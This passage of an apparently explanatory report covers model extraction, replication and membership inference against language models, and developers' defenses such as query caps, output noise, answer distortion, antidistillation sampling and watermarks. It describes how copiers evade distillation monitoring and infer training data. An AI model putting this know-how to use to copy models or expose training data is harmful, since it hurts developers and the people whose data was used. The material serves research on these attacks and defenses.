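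Other weaknesses are specific to one model. In the same experiment, the most effective prompt pattern usually differed between models from different runs, so an attacker would learn little from a replica about which pattern works best on the target. The same goes for a hidden trigger planted in the target's training data or a fault from one unlucky training run. An extracted copy may not show these either, unless the copier happens to send queries that bring them out.

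Someone who can try only once, for instance with a printed patch at a guarded door, has good reason to put more effort into making a faithful copy. So does a tester who wants to show that a target is safe. The tester can confirm a weakness found on a replica with one query to the target, but failing to find any on the replica is poor evidence that the target has none.

### Private data and reference models

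A replica can help an attacker determine whether a text they already have was in the target's training data, which is called *membership inference*. It can't reveal private records that only the target's developer had. If a company trained its model on customers' letters, for example, an outsider couldn't find those letters by searching a replica.

An attacker can look for evidence that a text was in the target's training data by measuring how well the target predicts it, since models usually have a lower loss on text they were trained on. But a model may also have a low loss on a commonplace text that wasn't in its training data, so the attacker needs to know what loss to expect if the target was trained on the text and if it wasn't.

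*Reference models* supply this information. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many models with the target's architecture, each on a random half of a large pool of text. For any text $x$ in the pool, about half of the reference models have seen it and half have not. The attacker collects both groups' losses and asks which group the target's loss, $\ell$, fits better:

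$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\ell \mid x \text{ was in the training data})}{p(\ell \mid x \text{ was not in the training data})}.$$

A value well above 1 suggests that the target trained on the text, and a value near 1 tells the attacker nothing.

For example, suppose the losses in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. On an unusual letter, the reference models that were trained on it have an average loss of 2.0, and the others average 2.3. If the target's loss is 2.05, $\Lambda$ is about 20, which is fairly strong evidence that the letter was in its training data. On a standard legal notice, the averages are 1.00 and 1.02, and the target's loss is 1.00. The target predicts the notice much better than the letter, but $\Lambda$ is only 1.02.

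An attacker uses the reference models together to estimate how training on a text affects models of this kind, so none of them has to give the same answers as the target. To build them, the attacker needs the target's training recipe and a similar source of data. For this purpose, many low-fidelity replicas are more useful than one faithful copy.

Fidelity matters again if the service returns only text, because the attacker then can't see the target's loss. The attacker could use a copy to estimate that loss, but only if the copy closely reproduced the target's confidence. Jagielski and colleagues had this use in mind.

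Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models in the style of GPT-2 to test how well the method works on language models. They used 128 reference models for each attack. Their main measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a random text from the training data gets a higher score than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1. The table shows some of the results.

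| Target's weights | Training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | One pass through the data | 0.592 |
| 85 million | One pass | 0.699 |
| 302 million | One pass | 0.689 |
| 1,018 million | One pass | 0.553 |
| 44 million | One pass | 0.620 |
| 44 million | Two passes through half as much data | 0.744 |
| 140 million | Ten passes | 0.797 |

When the amount of data suited the model's size and the model saw each text only once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Going from 128 to 256 reference models improved it by only 0.2%, so adding more would hardly have helped. The conditions were also close to ideal for the attacker, because the reference models had the target's architecture and drew on the same pool of text. A replicator who had to guess the architecture or the text pool would probably do worse. For today's largest models, few attackers could afford to train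 even one reference model.

Repeated passes through the training data made the target models more vulnerable. If Thomas's shaky estimate of 42 passes through WebText is right, GPT-2 itself may be easier to attack in this way than a modern model trained on most of its data only once.

Membership inference also lacks the easy check that makes other findings from a replica useful. Of the 1,000 texts that scored highest in one attack by Hayes and colleagues, 713 had been in the target's training data, where guessing would have got about 500 right. A real attacker could not find out which 713 by asking the target. Getting the target to recite a text would confirm that it was in the training data, but even for the easiest of the 713, an attacker would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

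## What withholding details and monitoring queries can prevent

Anyone who extracts a model has to go through the developer's API, so the developer can count the queries, refuse them or change the answers. A replicator may never contact the developer, so the only defense against replication is to publish less, and that has to happen before anyone starts copying. MITRE lists both kinds of defense in ATLAS but doesn't sort them by whether they apply to extraction or replication, so the last column of this table is an inference from MITRE's descriptions.

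| ATLAS mitigation | What the developer does | Route it mainly hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Limit Public Release of Information | Publishes less about its technology, and even about its researchers and departments | Replication |
| Limit Model Artifact Release | Keeps back data, algorithms, architectures and saved weights, including any that merely resemble those in use | Replication |
| Predictive AI Output Obfuscation | Removes or rounds off confidence scores and similar details | Extraction |
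| Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate | Caps each user's requests | Extraction |
| Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production | Checks users' identities and monitors their queries | Extraction |

### Limiting queries

MITRE recommends capping requests over both short and long periods, and watching for people who spread their requests over many accounts. Caps alone would not have been enough against the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported, which made 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. Many ordinary customers send more than that, so a cap low enough to stop the campaigns would have blocked those customers too.

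Developers therefore also look for coordinated activity across accounts (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*). Copiers can try to evade this monitoring. OpenAI alleges, for example, that DeepSeek sent queries through third-party services to hide where they came from.

Query caps do even less against small extractions, such as those by Liang and colleagues, which used fewer than 100 queries per task. MITRE also concedes that caps may not help against attacks that need few requests or are run on an offline model. Caps can still hinder an attacker who checks findings on the target, because fewer checks mean a lower chance of success.

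### Returning less detail

The defenders' clearest success is the removal of token probabilities. With most of that detail gone, even a rough estimate of a model's width costs far more than the exact figure did in 2024. But honest users can no longer see how confident the model was in each token, which they might have used to decide which answers a person should check.

A developer can also keep returning scores but add random noise to them. Enough noise changes which answer scores highest, and the amount needed depends on the *margin*, the top answer's lead over the others. *Caliber* (2026) reports that when noise is measured relative to the margin, accuracy falls along the same S-shaped curve for every type of model tested, from image classifiers to language models. The developer can therefore choose an acceptable accuracy and calculate how much noise to add. Across more than thirty combinations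 of model and dataset, the resulting accuracy was within about 1% of the chosen value. This lets the developer predict the loss of accuracy for honest users, but it doesn't establish how much the noise hinders a copier.

*ADS-C* (2026) describes a defense for classifiers that keeps the top answer unchanged but distorts the other probabilities. This doesn't affect users who read only the label, but users who need all the probabilities, for instance to estimate a risk, get a poor approximation. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the KL divergence between the real and distorted probabilities was 0.8 to 0.9, compared with 0.073 between Copy R and its target in the earlier example. The same input always gets the same distortion, so a copier can't remove it by repeating a query and averaging the answers.

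A copier can still train on the labels alone, and may lose little by doing so. In experiments by Shafran and colleagues, copies learned about as fast from top answers as from full lists of probabilities. Distorting the probabilities probably does more to stop a copier from reproducing the target's confidence than from building an accurate classifier.

### Altering the text itself

Customers pay for a language model's text, so the developer can't withhold it, but some developers have restricted what surrounds it. According to Libon and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic return summaries of their models' reasoning in place of the full text. Anthropic also stopped letting users write the opening words of an answer for the model to continue, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that its API inserted descriptions of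 made-up tools into the model's instructions in some sessions.

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested what happens when a developer alters the answers. A model with 14 billion weights, the "teacher", answered 10,000 prompts. Jiang altered the answers in nine ways and trained a "student" with 7 billion weights on each version. For a benchmark $b$ on which a model scores $S_b$, the effect on the copier and the cost to honest users are

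$$\mathrm{DE}_b = \frac{S_b(\text{student, defended})}{S_b(\text{student, undefended})}, \qquad \mathrm{DC}_b = 1 - \frac{S_b(\text{teacher, defended})}{S_b(\text{teacher, undefended})}.$$

A developer wants both numbers to be low. Testing nine defenses on three benchmarks gave 27 values of DE, and 26 of them were between 0.93 and 1.03. In those 26 cases, the defense made almost no difference to the student. When another model paraphrased every answer as freely as possible, the student scored 69.4% on a mathematics test, compared with 67.8% when it learned from the original answers.

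Replacing 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones lowered the student's conversation rating from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its score on a programming test rose from 91.5% to 93.9%. A developer who used this defense on everyone would also give paying customers wrong answers 30% of the time.

Only one defense had a large effect. When Jiang removed the reasoning and left just the final answers, the student's mathematics score fell to 31.4%, although its programming didn't get worse. Customers who want to check a solution or learn from it would also lose the reasoning.

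The DE ratio leaves out how good the student was before training. Jiang deliberately chose a capable student from the same model family as the teacher, so the student may have had little to learn. In that case, a value near 1 would reflect the student's existing ability more than the failure of the defense. The fall in mathematics is also ambiguous, because the student may have lacked reasoning it needed from the teacher, or the bare answers may have taught it to skip steps it could already do.

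*Antidistillation sampling* takes a more targeted approach. At each step, the developer estimates how much each possible next token would harm a student trained on it, using a small stand-in model. If $p(t)$ is the teacher's usual probability for token $t$ and $d(t)$ is the estimated harm, the service picks tokens with probabilities

$$\tilde p(t) \propto p(t)\, e^{\lambda d(t)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defense. Suppose the teacher would write "so" with a probability of 0.7 and "thus" with a probability of 0.3, and the harm factor $e^{\lambda d(t)}$ is 1 for "so" and 3 for "thus". The weights become 0.7 and 0.9, so the service now writes "thus" 56% of the time. A reader wouldn't mind this change. But a token that harms the student can also be a wrong step in a calculation, and then the reader suffers as well.

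Libon and colleagues found that on grade-school mathematics problems, the student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by about 20%. The teacher's loss is a serious drawback for a service that people pay for correct answers. The student's loss also depends on what the copier does with the answers. Earlier evaluations had assumed that the copier sends each prompt once and trains on the answers as received. Libon and colleagues found that tidying the collected answers, with no further queries, raised the student's accuracy significantly.

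They propose that any claim about such a defense should state how many queries the assumed copier can send, how many different prompts the copier has, and what the API accepts and returns. Without these details, a developer or regulator may rely on a defense that works only against the least capable copiers. Jiang's results have the same limitation, since the copier in them also sent each prompt once and trained on the unfiltered answers.

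### Watermarks and tests of origin

A developer who can't prevent copying may still want to prove it afterwards. One way is to put a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern, in the model's text. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a division of the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, which changes at every step. The service makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count them. In $n$ tokens of unmarked text, about half should be green, and a count of $g$ is

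$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

standard deviations above that.

A model trained on enough marked text can become slightly more likely to produce green tokens. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 tokens from a suspected copy and 5,200 are green. Then $z$ is 4, and a score at least that high would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests. If only 50.5% of the copy's tokens were green, the developer would need 160,000 tokens to get the same score. These figures assume that the tokens are independent, so the developer has to avoid counting the same stock phrase repeatedly.

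A weak watermark has little effect on honest users, since the service only shifts choices between tokens that were likely anyway. When the model is almost certain of the next token, as in much computer code, the service has little room to add a mark. Testing for the watermark also requires access to the suspected copy, which its owner may keep private. Jiang recommends watermarking as a more robust protection than altering answers but didn't test it.

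A positive result would show that the copy's training data included marked text, but not that the copy's owner had queried the target. People publish text from commercial models on the web, so a replicator who gathered web pages could pick up the watermark by accident.

*Provenance tests* check whether two models are related without relying on a planted mark. The tester compares the models' answers or probabilities to see whether they agree more than those of unrelated models would. In the jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues, models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, which suggests that a tester could easily recognize a model made by fine-tuning the target's own weights. But models from separate runs were only slightly more alike when they shared training data, so a replica would look much like any other model of its type.

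A copy trained on the target's answers is harder to identify. When Liu and colleagues used a small Llama model to copy a large one, the two were probably already similar before the first query. A tester who compared them only with models from other companies might mistake that similarity for evidence of copying. The right comparison is with a model from the same family that was not trained on the target's answers.

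### Publishing less

Withholding details can make replication fail, and is probably one reason Leahy's GPT-2 rebuild was weak. But the students at Brown filled the same gaps by borrowing Grover's settings. One developer's secrecy therefore has limited effect if others publish what they know about similar models. MITRE notes that organizations often train open-source architectures on their own private data, in which case an outsider can learn the architecture elsewhere.

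Outsiders can also infer some of the details a developer withholds. To prevent this, the developer would have to withhold other things besides papers and datasets, including the tokenizer, which would inconvenience customers.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI tried to delay replication of GPT-2 by initially withholding the larger models. Solaiman and colleagues explain that OpenAI was concerned people might use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts on social media. Larger models wrote more coherently, so OpenAI released them from smallest to largest and used what it learned from each release to decide about the next. OpenAI also wanted to give researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to become more skeptical of what it read.

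Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, defended OpenAI's decision to withhold its full model in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), but predicted that a public version would probably appear within a few months. Zelikman also pointed out that governments and large companies had the most to gain from such a model and could afford to build their own. On this view, withholding mainly stops people with few resources.

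OpenAI's monitoring supports part of this argument. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse in public forums, but these people showed little technical understanding and no sign of carrying out their plans. State-backed groups were much harder to observe. So during the nine-month staged release, OpenAI withheld the model from amateurs who seemed unable to do much with it, while the actors it worried about most could have trained their own.

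In August 2019, OpenAI said it knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. It concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". The replicators' restraint had therefore helped keep such a model from the public for about six months. The Brown students then published theirs the same month, partly to show that it was feasible.

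Leahy, by contrast, had announced plans to publish but decided against it after talking with other researchers. By then Leahy knew that the model was too weak to do much harm, and described the decision as mostly symbolic. Leahy expected someone to succeed eventually and wanted cooperation to be the norm by that time.

Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Cohen said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for recognizing text they had generated. OpenAI had published samples from all four models in May, so researchers could work on detection without the weights. In Cohen's favor, though, OpenAI later found that detectors became more accurate and robust when trained on the larger models'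 text, and it gave easier detection as a reason for releasing the full model.

The other experts MIT Technology Review interviewed were divided. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, also defended it as a precedent, arguing that developers would one day have to decide what to do with far more powerful systems and would need past examples to learn from.

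OpenAI published its findings in November, when it released the full model:

- In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10. The next largest model scored 6.72 and the one below it 6.07.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 models to write propaganda for four extremist positions.
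- OpenAI's own detector recognized about 95% of the full model's text.
- OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. It also suggests that OpenAI had gained little by withholding the full model since August, when the second largest model came out.

The nine months did not produce an adequate detector either. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If one text in 100 is machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine text, only about 16% of the texts it flags will be machine-written.

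The lack of visible misuse is weak evidence that the delay worked. The staged release might have prevented misuse, but people also hadn't visibly misused the smaller models, which were already public. Leaks can also end a staged release early. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

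### What GPT-2's level costs now

The Brown students valued their training run at about $50,000. Since then, the cost of training a model at GPT-2's level has fallen more than a thousandfold. Andrej Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) is a public program for training small language models. Its users compete to reach GPT-2's level in the shortest time on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, which rents for about $24 an hour.

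| Run | Training time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019, on Google's chips | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| nanochat, 29 January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| nanochat, 4 March 2026 | 2.02 hours | $48 |
| nanochat, 9 March 2026 | 1.80 hours | $43 |

Apidog's *train your own chatgpt*, a software vendor's guide, lists a still later record of 1.65 hours, or about $40. Karpathy estimated that a two-hour run could cost about $15 on spare computing capacity that the provider can reclaim at any time. These figures exclude the experiments that led to the final run. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, an AI system working on its own found all the improvements behind the 9 March record.

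"GPT-2 level" here means a score above 0.256525 on CORE, which measures accuracy on 22 tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills. The winning models have their own tokenizer and much better training data than WebText, so there is no reason to expect them to make GPT-2's mistakes. A replicator who wanted high fidelity would have to follow GPT-2's original recipe, and could benefit from faster chips and software but not from better data or a better architecture.

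Random variation between runs also makes the threshold slightly imprecise. When Karpathy repeated the run behind the 2.02-hour record seven times, the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three were below GPT-2's. The 1.80-hour record beats GPT-2 more reliably, averaging 0.269 over five runs.

In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), Karpathy credits the savings to better hardware, software, algorithms and data. METR (2026) describes a contest in which entrants train a model to match a version of the smallest GPT-2, always on the same type of machine, so new hardware can't explain the gains. Between May 2024 and March 2026, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, about 31-fold.

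Karpathy put the fall in the cost of reaching GPT-2's level at about 2.5-fold a year, as quoted by Willison (2026). If other models followed the same trend, an outsider with a budget of $B$ would have to wait

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln 2.5}$$

years to match a model whose training cost $C$. For a model that cost $100 million, someone with $1 million would wait about five years, but a rival with $50 million would wait only about nine months. Expense therefore holds back small groups for much longer than it holds back serious competitors. The trend itself depends partly on openness, because many of the savings came from methods and datasets that other people had published. If every developer kept such things secret, costs would probably fall more slowly.

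The evidence from larger models loosely fits this pattern. OpenAI described GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, in May 2020, and Meta announced OPT, a model of the same size built to match it, two years later. In March 2026, *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) described a 72-billion-weight model that about 20 participants had trained together over the internet, each with eight GPUs. Clark judged it comparable to a good model of 2023 or 2024. This is a better guide to what a loose group of outsiders can do than to how far the best open models trail closed ones, because companies with far more computing power build the best open models.

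### What secrecy costs outside research

OpenAI tried to reduce the harm to research by giving four outside organizations access to the unreleased GPT-2, under legal agreements that took extensive negotiation. These partnerships produced the credibility survey and the study of extremist propaganda. But a developer that chooses its own auditors can also drop them, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that auditors may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results. It suggests that a neutral board decide who gets early access. It also notes that open models can help people who work in languages with too little text to train a model from scratch.

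Secrecy also makes copying harder to study. The experiments on Pythia's random seeds and on recovering OLMo 2's training examples both depended on public training data. Outsiders can't run either experiment on the largest commercial models, so they have to guess from smaller models how much a replica would differ from its target.
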